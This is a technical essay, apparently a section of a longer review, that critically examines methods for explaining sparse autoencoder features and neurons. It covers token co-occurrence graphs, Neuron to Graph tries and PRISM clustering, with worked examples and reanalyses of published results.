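Suppose the feature in the bone example fires only on "bone" and "osteomyelitis". "Cells" then has nothing to do with the activations, but its weighted degree is 6, compared with 2 for "osteomyelitis". Deleting "the" changes these figures to 4 and 1, and PageRank and eigenvector centrality also rank "cells" higher. The simple TF-IDF score correctly ranked "osteomyelitis" above "cells", because "osteomyelitis" is so rare in the rest of the corpus.

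One activating word is enough to bring a snippet into the examples, so words that can each activate the feature need not appear together. Suppose a feature fires equally often on each of the seven weekdays, and every window contains one weekday and the same number of different tokens. A token's weighted degree is then proportional to the number of windows that contain it. Each weekday appears in a seventh of the windows, so any word that appears in more, perhaps "morning" or "meeting", outranks every weekday. With $m$ interchangeable words, the cutoff is $1/m$, so context words outrank the activating words more easily when the feature is broad. Ranking by raw word count has the same problem.

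Linguists call the relation between words that appear together, such as "hermetically" and "sealed", syntagmatic, and the relation between words that can replace each other, such as "hungry" and "thirsty" in a sentence about a wolf, paradigmatic (Sahlgren, 2008, *The distributional hypothesis*). Counting shared windows finds syntagmatic pairs. To find paradigmatic pairs, one has to check whether the two words have the same neighbors.

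Sahlgren applied both methods to "knife" in the same ten million words of English school texts. Counting which words appeared with "knife" in passages of about 150 words gave "cut", "blade", "spoon" and "cutterhead", along with Noni and Nimuk, a boy and his dog in a story about a knife. Looking for words that had similar neighbors to "knife", within two words on either side, gave "hammer", "hat", "shovel", "pencil" and, again, "spoon".

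Even near-synonyms can fail to appear together. Lemaire and Denhière (*Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity*, 2008) searched 24 million words of the newspaper *Le Monde* from 1999. They found "internet" 131 times and "web" 94 times, but never together.

A longer stretch of text is more likely to contain any given pair of words. Lemaire and Denhière describe a method that compares words by how often they share a web page. It correctly answered 73.75% of 80 four-option synonym questions. Critics attribute this to writers varying their words to avoid repetition, which they have little occasion to do within ten tokens. In a window as long as a page, though, almost any two words can appear together, so an edge gives less information about either word. Sahlgren found that researchers had used windows from three words to 1,000 characters, seldom with a theoretical reason.

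The graph contains some information about substitutes, although centrality scores don't use it. With "the" deleted from the bone example, the only neighbor of "osteomyelitis" is "infection", and the only other neighbor of "infection" is "bone". So "bone" is the only word that shares a neighbor with "osteomyelitis". Merging the two words would create a node that is in all five snippets. *Choosing the Word Most Typical in Context Using a Lexical Co-occurrence Network* uses indirect links like this to choose between near-synonyms. It gives them less weight than direct links but finds that they are necessary.

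Merging words by their neighbors can also combine words with different meanings. "Good" and "bad" both appear before "news", and in the bone example "fracture" resembles "cells" because both appear with "bone". Five snippets are far too few for this method, and even a few hundred may not be enough for rare words.

### Context that belongs to something else

Hub tokens such as "the" are the easiest irrelevant neighbors to recognize, since they are linked to many other tokens because they are common everywhere. Topic words are harder to remove. If most of a feature's strong examples come from medical articles, "patients" will appear in many windows even if it has no effect on the feature. It will look distinctive compared with general web text, but not compared with medical text that doesn't activate the feature.

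*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* uses a similar comparison to choose which features to put in a graph. Many of the features active on a biology textbook track punctuation, formatting or general textbook language. To remove them before building the graph, the method compares the book with textbooks on world history and geology. The choice of comparison texts matters here too, because the history and geology books help identify features for textbook prose but couldn't separate a feature for bones from one for biology in general.

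Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues center each window on the activating token, so roughly half of the tokens in the window come after it and could not have affected the activation.

Other tokens in the window may be relevant to a different feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests that a model's vector at the token "Canada" might combine directions for countries, North America, nouns and words that start with C. The features for all four would get the same window. If "hockey" is nearby, it enters the graph of the feature for words that start with C, even though it is unrelated to that feature.

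Such strays matter because some features tend to fire together. If features fired independently, the strays would usually differ from one window to the next. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that some pairs of features fire on the same token much more often than chance would predict. In the larger GPT-2 Small dictionaries they examined, about 30 features were active on an average token. When two features usually fire together, most of their windows are the same, so their token graphs will be similar even if the features respond to different properties.

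One example from Clarke and colleagues is a group of eight features for days of the week. One feature fires on "Tuesday", and another, number 8838, looks almost identical from its strongest examples. When they examined the whole group, they found that 8838 is active alongside the features for individual days when the day's name has no space before it. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Tuesday" with and without a leading space. A token graph for 8838 would probably put "Tuesday" at the center, and the usual step of trimming spaces would remove the only clue to what the feature adds.

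Clarke and colleagues also had to deal with features that are active on very many tokens. For each pair of features, they divide the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. Applying this correction to the words in the bone example narrows the gap between "the" and "bone", but "the" still ranks first, with 2.40 against 2.25.

Both problems should be smaller in large dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues found that wider SAEs had fewer and smaller groups of features that fire together, and that most features in the groups they studied could still be understood individually.

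### Co-occurrence inside the feature

Sometimes the surrounding context is part of the feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that an SAE with too few features merges concepts that occur together. In one artificial example, they trained an SAE with a single feature to represent two concepts. The second concept appeared in a fifth of the cases where the first did, and never without it. The trained feature pointed mainly toward the first concept but included about a quarter as much of the second, because the mixture reduced the reconstruction error. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they found signs of such mixing at every size they tested, up to 65,536 features.

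Limiting how many features can be active at once has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 50 concepts, with 11 present on average, and allowed an SAE only five active features. Its mixed features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for features that matched the true concepts under the same limit, so training favored the mixed ones. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a critical level of co-occurrence for its own SAE training method. The concepts must occur together less often than that for the method to recover them all.

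"Cells" could be a partly correct explanation for a feature like this. The learned direction might contain some of the concept of cells because cells and bones often appear in the same texts. But the graph would look much the same if the feature responded only to bones, so we can't tell from the edges alone which is true.

The opposite error is also possible. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that seems to fire on cities in the United States but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, where more specific features fire instead. A snippet that lists Chicago, Boston and New York would still give "New York" edges to the other two. A high score for "New York" would then support the correct general theme, but also the wrong prediction that the feature fires on New York.

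### Repeated windows and lost order

A single sentence can give an edge a weight of 5. Suppose a feature is active on all five tokens of "till the cows come home", and each active token gets its own ten-token window. All five windows then contain both "cows" and "home", so the edge between them passes the minimum weight of 3 that Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues use. Text repeated across documents has the same effect. Two hundred windows from one template are closer to one observation than to two hundred, just as Noni and Nimuk became neighbors of "knife" because of one story. Counting the different sources that contain a pair, instead of the windows, would remove much of this repetition.

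Undirected edges also discard word order. "Don't stop" and "stop, don't" produce the same edge, although the first encourages someone to continue and the second pleads with them to stop. Clarke and colleagues found a stronger counterexample in GPT-2, a group of five features that fire inside the random-looking strings at the end of social media links, such as "e2zNEIdX". Four of them respond to different sections of the string, and the fifth responds mainly to lowercase letters. The neighboring tokens are an arbitrary mix of letters and digits, so graphs for the four would probably look alike. The four differ in how far into the string they fire, which the edges don't record.

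For ordinary word meanings, a little information about order may be enough. Sahlgren reports that recording whether a neighbor came before or after a word improved models of which words can replace each other, but recording the full word order did not. Knowing only whether a neighbor came before or after would not help with the link features, which depend on distance.

### What the edges add to word counts

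Keyword extraction, where the assumptions mostly hold, gives some indication of how much edges help. In tests by Ushio and colleagues, SingleRank and TF-IDF matched human keywords about equally often. TF-IDF scored 42.2 and SingleRank 41.2 on a measure of how high the first correct phrase ranked, averaged over individual documents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ushio and colleagues suggest that counts are good at finding one correct keyword and that graphs may produce a more coherent set.

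SingleRank did worse relative to TF-IDF on collections whose documents had a large vocabulary. A feature's pooled examples are likely to have a large vocabulary too, which is a reason to expect the graph to help less with features than with keywords, though the comparison covered only 15 collections.

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues tested whether the shape of a sparse feature's graph could help group similar features. They generated 78,749 tokens of text from templates in 13 styles, including Python code, web links, email headers and Japanese. They ran the text through GPT-2 Small, selected 2,048 of the 24,576 features in an SAE at layer 6, and built a token graph for each.

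To compare the graphs, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues adapted the Weisfeiler–Lehman method, a 1968 procedure for telling graphs apart. Each token starts with a number that depends on its weighted degree. In each of three rounds, the token's number becomes a weighted average of its neighbors' numbers. Two features count as similar if their graphs end up with similar distributions of numbers. A feature for brackets could therefore match one for French words if the tokens in both graphs had similar patterns of links. They then sorted the features into ten clusters.

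They checked the clusters against a simple classification. A feature was symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed, depending on which type was most common among its top 30 tokens. Purity is the share of features that have the most common type in their cluster. If $n_{c,y}$ is the number of features of type $y$ in cluster $c$, and $N$ is the total number of features, then

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \max_y n_{c,y}.$$

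The graph method had a purity of 0.760. Clustering by the features' decoder directions gave 0.754, and clustering by a histogram of each feature's top tokens gave 0.854.

These figures look high because most of the features are symbolic. The largest count in a cluster is at least the number of symbolic features there, so

$$P \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_{c,\text{symbolic}} = \frac{N_{\text{symbolic}}}{N}.$$

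Purity equals the share of symbolic features when symbolic is the most common type in every cluster. This happened in a version of the study with directed edges, where purity was 0.754, so about 1,544 of the 2,048 features must be symbolic. Labeling every feature symbolic, without clustering anything, would also score 0.754. The decoder directions scored no higher than that.

The cluster sizes and purities imply that the graph method matched 1,556 features, a gain of 12. The entire gain comes from the one cluster where alphabetic features are the most common type. It has 83 alphabetic features and, by subtraction, about 71 symbolic ones. The other nine clusters contain more than 400 features that aren't symbolic.

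Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues emphasize alphabetic purity more, which was 0.516 for the graph and 0.000 for the decoder directions. But this measure averages only over clusters in which alphabetic features are the most common type. It is zero if there is no such cluster and jumps to about a half as soon as there is one.

They also removed parts of the graph method and tried other ways to compare features. The table gives the average purity over ten random starts of the clustering, and roughly how many more features are labelled correctly than if all were called symbolic.

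| Basis for comparing features | Purity | Features gained |
|---|---|---|
| Graph shape | 0.757 | 7 |
| Graph shape, edges removed | 0.754 | 0 |
| Graph shape, starting numbers shuffled | 0.768 | 29 |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | 0 |
| Edge weights compared directly | 0.769 | 31 |
| Overlap between top-token lists | 0.839 | 174 |
| Histogram of top tokens | 0.853 | 203 |

Removing the edges eliminated the gain, so the edges contribute something. But shuffling the starting numbers among the tokens improved the result, which is hard to explain if those numbers carry useful information about the features. This improvement also suggests that a gain of 7 or 12 features is too small to mean much.

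The histogram's large lead is partly due to how the test defines feature types. The types come from the same 30 tokens that the histogram counts, so a feature whose list is full of punctuation is symbolic by definition. The graph method also starts from those tokens, but it discards their identity and must infer the type from the pattern of links. The histogram's score is therefore weak evidence that token lists capture what features respond to.

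The study's robustness checks don't show how stable the graph method is, because changing the settings also changed the feature types themselves. Purity ranged from 0.655 to 0.812 across 12 combinations of window size, number of tokens and minimum edge weight. Since purity can't be lower than the share of the most common type, symbolic features made up at most 65.5% of the total in the lowest case.

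In another check, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues ran newly generated Python code through GPT-2 and found that 2,030 of the 2,048 features were active on it. They then clustered these features again but, by their description, reused the similarities from the original graphs. The new clusters agreed closely with the old ones, as expected with only 18 features removed. Whether graphs built from the Python code would have given the same clusters is unknown.

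The study shows, at most, that the shape of a token graph carries a little information about a feature's type that clustering the decoder directions in the same way did not reveal. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues don't claim to explain individual features, and they didn't use any graph to predict where a feature would fire. A graph could contain exactly the right words for a feature and still have the same shape as the graphs of many unrelated features.

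## What if the graph is built by deleting and replacing words?

A co-occurrence graph records which tokens appear near an activation. Researchers can find out which of those tokens the activation depends on by deleting or replacing them and running the model again. Foote, Nanda and colleagues showed in *Neuron to Graph* (2023) that a program can do this for every neuron in a small model and turn the results into a graph. Others have since applied the method, usually called N2G, to sparse features.

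### From an example to a path

The feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" can serve as an example. The activations here are invented, and "don't" counts as one token. One of the feature's examples is "When it gets hard, don't stop", where the activation on "stop" is 8. N2G processes this example in four steps.

1. **Shorten.** The program finds the token with the highest activation and drops all the other text. It then restores the earlier tokens one at a time, nearest first, until the activation is at least half its original value. "Stop" alone gives 1 and "don't stop" gives 7, so the program keeps these two tokens.
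2. **Mask.** It replaces each remaining context token in turn with a meaningless padding token and measures how far the activation falls. Masking "don't" lowers it from 7 to 1.
3. **Replace.** A second language model, DistilBERT, proposes other words for each important context token. The program keeps a new phrase if its activation is more than half that of the shortened example, which here means more than 3.5. "Can't stop" passes with 6 and "won't stop" with 5, but "must stop" fails with 1.
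4. **Merge.** Each phrase becomes a path that starts at the activating token and runs backwards through the text. Unimportant tokens become wildcards, each of which matches any one token. Paths that start with the same tokens share those nodes and then branch, forming a structure called a trie.

The masking step calculates the importance of token $k$ as

$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a},$$

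where $a$ is the activation before masking and $a_{\text{masked}}$ is the activation with token $k$ masked. For "don't", this is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. "Neuron to Graph" prints the fraction upside down, but Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, an earlier and shorter account, give it correctly. They treat a token as important if its score is above 0.75.

Suppose a second example is "I hope they don't ever stop", with an activation of 7. The shortest ending that keeps at least half of this activation is "don't ever stop", at 6. Masking "don't" lowers the activation to 1, but masking "ever" lowers it only to 5.5, so "ever" becomes a wildcard. Each path also stores its activation divided by the highest value in the training data, which is 10 in this example. If we leave out any replacements in the second example, the graph has four paths.

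| Path, read backwards from the activating token | Stored activation |
|---|---|
| stop ← don't | 0.7 |
| stop ← can't | 0.6 |
| stop ← won't | 0.5 |
| stop ← any one token ← don't | 0.6 |

To predict activations on new text, the program checks each token against the start of every path and then works backwards. If it reaches the end of a path, it returns the stored activation, and otherwise it returns 0. The graph predicts 0.6 on "stop" in "You can't stop here" and 0 in "the bus stop". It also predicts 0.6 in "If you don't, stop", because the comma matches the wildcard, even though "stop" is a command there. It predicts 0 in "They don't really ever stop", because two words separate "don't" from "stop" and the path allows exactly one. Running the model on these sentences would show which predictions are wrong.

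Researchers look at a simplified picture of the trie. It omits the wildcards and merges identical tokens at the same depth, so it seems to allow gaps of any length and some combinations of words that don't appear on any path in the trie.

### What an edge means

In a co-occurrence graph of the same two examples, "hard", "hope" and "they" would all have edges to "stop", but in the N2G graph only "don't" and its replacements do. The edge from "don't" is there because masking that word removed most of the activation. The edge also preserves word order, so the graph distinguishes "don't stop" from "stop, don't".

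The method also handles words that can replace each other better. Suppose again that the bone feature fires only on "bone" and "osteomyelitis". Either word is enough to activate the feature, so the shortening step removes everything else, including "cells", which every centrality score ranked above "osteomyelitis". This leaves two separate one-word graphs. But the replacement step changes only the context, not the activating token, so the graph would lack a third activating word, such as "femur", unless one of the examples contained it.

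Foote and colleagues point out that the graph of a polysemantic neuron often has disconnected parts. One neuron's graph has three, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". But disconnected parts can also belong to a single concept, as they do for the bone feature.

Finding these edges takes more computation than counting co-occurrences, because N2G runs the model again for every token it restores, masks or replaces. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues could build their co-occurrence graphs from activations they had already collected. Foote and colleagues needed about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor to process the 18,432 neurons in their model, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

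### The original test on neurons

Foote and colleagues studied a six-layer model trained on the Pile. Its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which tends to make them easier to interpret. For each neuron, they built a graph from ten of the twenty texts that activated it most strongly, then used the graph to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum.

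They compared the graphs with two lookup tables. One predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that made it fire in the ten training texts. The other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | Token table precision | Token table recall | Five-token table precision | Five-token table recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
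| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

N2G kept most of the token table's recall and had 1.5 to 2 times its precision, but more than 60% of the firings it predicted in the last layer were wrong. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline in precision to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract things and needing more context. For example, one neuron in layer 4 depends on the words "category: reptiles" and then, at varying distances, on "idae", the ending of scientific names such as Gekkonidae.

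The token table also shows that ten examples were too few. Its recall of 0.78 in layer 4 means that, for the average neuron, 22% of the firings in the test texts were on tokens that had never made it fire in the training texts. All twenty texts were among the neuron's strongest examples, so the test doesn't show how often a graph would wrongly predict firing in ordinary text.

Researchers can search the graphs because they consist of tokens. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as an activating token, and found a neuron that seems to fire on any repeated sequence. N2G helped them notice this rule, but its graphs can't represent it. A path can specify a particular token or allow any token, but it can't require a token to match an earlier one.

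### Use on sparse features

Gao and colleagues chose N2G over language-model explanations to measure precision. The automated score then in use depended mostly on recall, so "stop" scored well as an explanation for the "don't stop" feature. Measuring precision takes a lot of text because a sparse feature is rarely active, and having GPT-4 make a prediction for every token would be extremely expensive. A trie can make these predictions by lookup. In exchange, Gao and colleagues accepted explanations that can express much less than an English sentence.

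They also simplified the method. They started from up to 16 random activations of each feature rather than its strongest ones, and used another 16 to measure recall. They shortened each example and tested which positions could be wildcards, but describe no replacement step. They added a check that inserts a padding token at the beginning of the text to find features that depend on a token's position.

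Gao and colleagues mainly compared TopK and ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar sparsity. Graphs for TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of graphs for ReLU features and slightly lower precision, at over 0.9 times the level. They judged this a good trade because it raised the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To use invented figures, if precision falls from 0.60 to 0.54 while recall rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the harmonic mean rises from 0.48 to 0.57. They take the result as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations, which no short pattern would cover.

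Features were generally easier to explain when the SAE had more features in total and fewer active at once. The exception was an SAE with 2,048 features and 512 active on each token, where many features were active on almost every token. If a feature is active on 90% of tokens, a single wildcard, which matches any token, has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1. Both measures depend only on whether the feature is active, so an explanation can score well without predicting how strongly the feature activates.

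A stricter test does take account of the strength. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-2 with the graphs' predictions in place of the real activations of every feature in the SAE. They first multiplied each feature's predictions $s$ by a constant to bring them as close as possible to the true activations $a$. The constant that minimizes the average of $(a-cs)^2$ is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

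In the best case, GPT-2 then predicted text better than a bigram model, which sees only the last token. But the graphs lost most of what the SAE's own reconstruction preserved. They therefore contain some information about the features, though far from all of it. As with neurons, the graphs worked better in earlier layers.

### Retrieval and reasoning

N2G needs an activating token to start from, and some sparse features don't have one. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) studied an embedding model for search, which gives each document a single vector. For each feature, they took the 512 documents that activate it most strongly. To get a sequence of activations, they ran the model on each document's first token, then on its first two tokens, and so on. They then built a trie and had GPT-4o mini summarize it.

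Many of the labels name a subject, such as "korea, seoul, music, culture, tourism". Another is "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", and its feature is among the strongest for a passage about the cost of divorce attorneys. Tennis courts and courts of law have little in common except the word, so the feature may well respond to "court". A topic label based on whole passages could have hidden this.

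Other labels seem to come from the method. One feature, active on a question about American football, is labeled "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron". GPT-4o mini may have summarized its instructions instead of the trie. Kang and colleagues don't report precision or recall for the tries, so their results don't show how many labels have this problem.

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose features describe a whole step of a model's written reasoning, then built N2G graphs for those features. With the loosest limit on feature activity, the graphs had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80% on grade-school mathematics. With the tightest limit, these fell to 46% and 63%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a tight limit forces several concepts into one feature.

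This is the opposite of the trend that Gao and colleagues found, and features that are active nearly everywhere may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues compared the sets of features active on different mathematics steps. On average, the features that two steps shared made up 67% of all the features active on either. If the sets are about the same size, a feature active on one step has a chance of about

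$$\frac{2 \times 0.67}{1 + 0.67} = 0.80$$

of being active on another. For a feature that is active on 80% of steps, a pattern that matches everything has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%. Yang and colleagues don't compare their graphs with such a pattern, so it is hard to tell how much of the 79% and 80% the graphs' words account for.

### What the graph misses

N2G matches exact tokens. For one feature shown by Wu and colleagues, it returned "Final Fant", the beginning of "Final Fantasy", several times and "Metal Gear" once. A person can see that these are video games, but the graph would not predict that the feature activates on a game missing from the examples. Foote and colleagues suggested future work on matching concepts instead of tokens. *Semantic Regexes* (2026) moves in that direction with a structured language that combines patterns of wording and meaning. Its descriptions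 were as accurate as ordinary English ones.

This method has more trouble with features that respond to meaning spread over a passage. Suppose a feature detects medical text, and its activation on the word "results" is 2 plus 0.5 for each of the 16 preceding words, or 10 in all. The shortening step stops after restoring six words, when the activation reaches 5. Masking any one of the six lowers it only to 4.5, so each has an importance of 0.1 and becomes a wildcard. The only specific token left is "results", and the graph predicts activation on nearly every use of that word, medical or not. For features like this, it may be better not to look for an activating token. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) treats each 128-token passage as a single unit and instructs the explainer to describe a shared topic, style or purpose without searching for a trigger.

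The shortened and masked texts are also unlike what the model normally reads, so an activation can fall for reasons unrelated to the missing word, such as a change in position. Gao and colleagues note that in most layers of GPT-2, the internal vector of a text's first token is more than ten times as long as other tokens' vectors. If the program tests "stop" by itself, "stop" becomes the first token, and a low activation may reflect that position rather than the absence of "don't".

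One way around this is to leave the text intact and calculate which tokens contributed to the activation. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) trace how much each earlier token added through the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They hide low-contributing tokens only when they show the text to a language model for labeling. But the calculation holds the attention pattern fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if a word were absent.

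### "Prior to Chomsky's work"

Wu and colleagues argue that N2G can remove the theme of the examples. Three of the strongest spans for one of their features contain "Before that", "Prior to Chomsky's work" and "Before the GPS". The first follows a mention of *History Magazine* as a source, and the third follows a numbered reference. Wu and colleagues interpret the theme as referring to related work. N2G deletes the magazine and the reference, leaving "before" and "prior to". It masks only the letters "Ch" in the Chomsky span, so most of the lost evidence for the theme was in the other two. The researchers give this as an example of the bias toward wording that they think explains N2G's low score in their comparison.

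But the feature may be responding to the shorter pattern. N2G removed the magazine and the reference because the activation stayed at at least half its original strength without them. People inferred the theme of citing earlier work from reading three spans, and that theme may play no part in the activation. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) makes the simpler explanation more plausible in general, with evidence that SAEs organize many of their features around common short token sequences.

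The deletion doesn't settle which explanation is right, because N2G can remove words that account for up to half the activation. If "Before the GPS" gives an activation of 5 and the full span gives 9, N2G drops the reference even though it adds 4. A better test would use new sentences that fit only one of the two explanations.

| Sentence | Contains "before" | Cites a source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rain, we ate outside. | yes | no |
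| The second reference describes the same method. | no | yes |
| According to the second reference, sailors used the stars before the GPS. | yes | yes |
| We ate outside. | no | no |

If the feature is equally active on the first and third sentences and inactive on the others, N2G's shorter pattern is right. If it is active only on the third, both properties are necessary, and N2G was wrong to remove the citation. If it is active on the first but more strongly on the third, the citation increases the activation but isn't necessary. Each row would need many sentences, including some with "prior to" and some that express the same idea without either phrase, such as "ten years earlier".

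Liu and colleagues already use a similar standard for explanations in general. An explanation passes only if at least 80% of new texts that fit it activate the feature and at least 80% of near misses do not. "Before" and "references to earlier work" could both be tested this way, using texts that fit only one explanation as near misses for the other.

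## What if the examples have several things in common, or nothing?

A feature could respond to the word "before" in some of its examples and to a cited source in others. An explanation that mentioned only one of these would be correct but incomplete. An explainer that must return one phrase can describe the largest group of examples and ignore the rest, or choose a phrase broad enough to cover them all.

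*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a GPT-2 neuron with a common behavior and a rare one. Examples of the common behavior outnumber examples of the rare one almost 50 to 1. An explainer that sees 40 random examples of this neuron has about a 45% chance of seeing none of the rare behavior. If it does see a rare example, it may treat that example as uninformative, which some prompts allow. A label that covers only the common behavior would fit nearly every strong example, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a second behavior.

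One neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, activates on objects ranging from cellphones to rulers, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A label such as "handheld objects" covers both, but it is so broad that it also covers forks, keys and hairbrushes, and nothing suggests that those activate the neuron.

### Grouping the examples before labeling them

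*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that sorts the examples into groups before an explainer sees them.

1. **Sample.** The program runs the model on 512-token excerpts of web text and averages the unit's activation over each excerpt. It then takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its general meaning.
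3. **Cluster.** The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of five centers, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing.
4. **Describe.** Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster, with the strongest tokens in brackets, and writes a short description.

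Every unit therefore gets five descriptions. The program embeds them and averages the cosine similarity of all ten pairs to estimate how polysemantic the unit is. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a low average suggests that the unit has several meanings.

OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic (having a single meaning). PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. These may overlap more than they seem, since "an hour" is both a time period and a phrase with an indefinite article.

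The PRISM researchers tested about 60 units in each of four models. For each description, Gemini wrote ten new texts, and the researchers compared the unit's activations on these with those on 1,000 control texts. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a text written for the description activates the unit more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they scored OpenAI's single descriptions for GPT-2 XL and those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models.

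| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Earlier single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small sparse features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 sparse features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Taking the best of five descriptions gives PRISM five attempts to OpenAI's one. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single descriptions. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, and is still a large improvement. PRISM's descriptions also averaged 0.65, so a typical one was about as accurate as OpenAI's.

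PRISM did no better than the earlier method on sparse features, and the researchers conclude that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than sparse features. The evidence for this is weak. The neurons and sparse features came from different models, so differences between the models could explain the result. Averaging over a long text also dilutes the activation of a feature that fires on a single token. Finally, the published formula for AUC counts a tie as a failure, and a sparse feature that is inactive on both texts produces a tie. This could explain how the Gemma average fell below chance.

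A second measure gives the opposite result. It divides the difference in average activation between the two groups of texts by the standard deviation on the control texts. With the best of five descriptions, sparse features scored 6.01 and 5.26, and neurons scored 2.98 and 1.24. But the scores varied greatly between features, with a standard deviation of 41.40 for GPT-2 Small.

PRISM doesn't have to use only the strongest texts. For GPT-2 XL neurons, sampling from the top quarter of activations also gave a best-of-five AUC of 0.85. Sampling from the bottom quarter gave 0.69, hardly better than the 0.68 for descriptions of randomly assembled clusters. The main practical obstacle is computing time. Producing the descriptions takes about nine minutes per unit on one A100 graphics processor, so a million features would take 17 years.

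### What happens with exactly five clusters

A unit gets five clusters even if it has only one meaning. For one neuron in the PRISM study, nearly every description mentions units of time, so a reader can see that the clusters belong together. This would be harder to see if the explainer described one cluster as recipes and another as obituaries. If a unit has six meanings, at least two of them must share a cluster.

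Rare meanings can end up in the wrong cluster even when there are enough clusters. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances between the vectors and their centers:

$$J = \sum_c \sum_{x\in c} \lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the center of cluster $c$. Suppose 980 excerpts share a common theme, 20 share a rare one, and k-means has to form two clusters. The common theme has two equal halves, perhaps news and fiction, whose centers are a distance $d$ apart. The rare group is a distance $D$ from the nearer half.

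Separating the two halves reduces the sum by

$$\frac{490\times 490}{980}\,d^2 = 245\,d^2,$$

while putting the rare group in with one of them increases it by

$$\frac{490\times 20}{510}\,D^2 \approx 19.2\,D^2.$$

Splitting the common theme therefore gives the smallest sum whenever $d$ is more than about 0.28 times $D$, so the rare group can be over three times as far away as the halves are from each other and still not get its own cluster. The same can happen with five clusters if the common theme has enough subtopics. The PRISM paper leaves the effect of changing the number of clusters to future work.

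### Clustering by what the unit reads

PRISM groups texts by their general meaning, which may not be what activates the unit. Foote instead uses the part of the model's internal vector that the unit reads. If $h$ is the vector at the activating token and $w$ is the list of the neuron's input weights, the neuron embedding is

$$e = h\odot w,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists number by number. Apart from a constant, the sum of the numbers in $e$ is the neuron's activation before its activation function. The embedding therefore shows how much each number in the vector contributed.

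In an invented example, the four numbers in the vector stand for medicine, football, dates and prices. The neuron's weights are (0, 0, 1, 1), so it responds only to dates and prices.

| Text | Internal vector | Neuron embedding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical article, at a date | (3, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Medical article, at a price | (3, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Football report, at a date | (0, 3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 |

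The internal vectors of the two medical articles have a cosine similarity of 0.69, while those of the two texts with dates have a similarity of 0.31. Clustering by the whole vector would group the medical articles together and suggest a feature for medicine. With neuron embeddings, the similarity is 0 for the medical articles and 1 for the texts with dates, so the texts with dates are grouped together.

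If a network spreads each concept over many numbers, as the superposition hypothesis holds, multiplying a real vector by the weights removes only some of the irrelevant content.

Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 Small and kept up to 100 examples per neuron that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. Foote then clustered each neuron's examples, starting with every example on its own and merging the closest clusters until none were within a distance of 0.5 (1 minus cosine similarity). The number of clusters can therefore differ between neurons. One neuron had six, including two related ones about numbers of events. The count also depends on the threshold, since a higher one would merge more clusters.

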